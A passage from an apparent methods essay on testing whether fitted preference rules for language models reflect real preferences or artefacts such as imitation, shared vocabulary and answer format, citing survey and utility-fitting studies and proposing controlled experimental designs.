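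A result from Khan and colleagues suggests that a model can try to imitate people and do it badly. They also asked models to answer the questions from their opinion survey as people from each country would. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's real answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. When an automated method improved the prompt using half of the questions and the human answers to them, the ratio fell to 1.94. Part of the distance may come from averaging, because a country's figures presumably combine many people's answers while a model picks one answer per question.

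The researcher should therefore also ask the model what a typical programmer would choose in each context. A model that imitates programmers, but wrongly believes that tired programmers love fixing bugs, will choose to fix the bug too. The researcher should therefore use the model's own beliefs about programmers to predict what imitation would produce, and use the survey of real programmers to check those beliefs.

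### Testing for surface cues

Surface cues are the easiest rival explanation to separate because the researcher controls the words. She can describe software work in plain language and other work in technical language, as in the example of the birthday cards for a software company. She should also reword the option. If the model chooses "fix a small bug" more often because it shares words with the programming session, the effect should weaken when the option becomes "find out why the page shows last month's prices".

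Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence on how technical text affects preferences. They revealed a software-engineering prompt in ten stages and fitted utilities for a few options at each stage. They conclude that the utilities hardly changed. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted trends had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

Those slopes may matter more than they appear to. If they measure the change per stage, an option with a slope of 0.07 would gain about 0.6 over the nine steps. In a Thurstonian model with standard deviations of 1, that would raise its probability of being chosen from 0.50 to 0.67 against an option that started out equally attractive and didn't change. But there were only seven options, and noise may explain some of the trends. A more relevant experiment would reveal the technical text in the same stages but use pairs such as the bug and the poem, where one option shares vocabulary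 with the text.

### Changing how the model answers

A rule could also depend on the form of the answer. If the model favours the bug in software contexts only when it has to reply "A" or "B", the rule describes that format as much as it describes the model. A preference should also appear when the model chooses a task without being given a list, rates the two tasks separately, divides an hour between them or starts on one.

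In the training experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, the forced choices of Llama 3.1 8B predicted its open-ended answers poorly, though larger models did better. Before training, the model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended questions. Training on forced choices greatly improved its agreement with the assembly, but it then named its highest-utility option in only 30.0% of open-ended questions.

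Changing only the format is harder than it sounds. A game and a questionnaire differ in their story as well as in the form of the answer, so the gap that Abels and colleagues found can't be attributed to either one. The public goods example suggests a way to separate them. Because the partner's contribution is fixed, each of the model's possible contributions leads to known earnings for both players. A researcher could present the same choice in four ways:

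| | The model writes a number from 0 to 10 | The model picks from two options |
|---|---|---|
| With the story of the game | How many tokens to contribute | Contribute nothing or everything |
| Without the story | How far to move from 14 and 8 tokens towards 10 and 16 | Take 14 and leave 8, or take 10 and leave 16 |

If the model is selfish in the top row and generous in the bottom row, the story affects its choices. If its choices differ between the columns, the form of the answer affects them. The same preferences should produce similar choices in all four cells, apart from sampling noise and wording effects.

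For the software rule, she could fit the rule to pairwise choices and then ask the model, in new contexts, to divide an hour between the bug and the poem. A choice probability of 0.75 doesn't have to translate into 45 minutes, because a model may consistently choose the bug and still give some time to the poem. But the bug should get more time in software contexts than in others. If it does, a habit of answering "A" or "B" in a certain way can't explain the rule. If it doesn't, she should limit her claim to pairwise choices until she has tested other formats.
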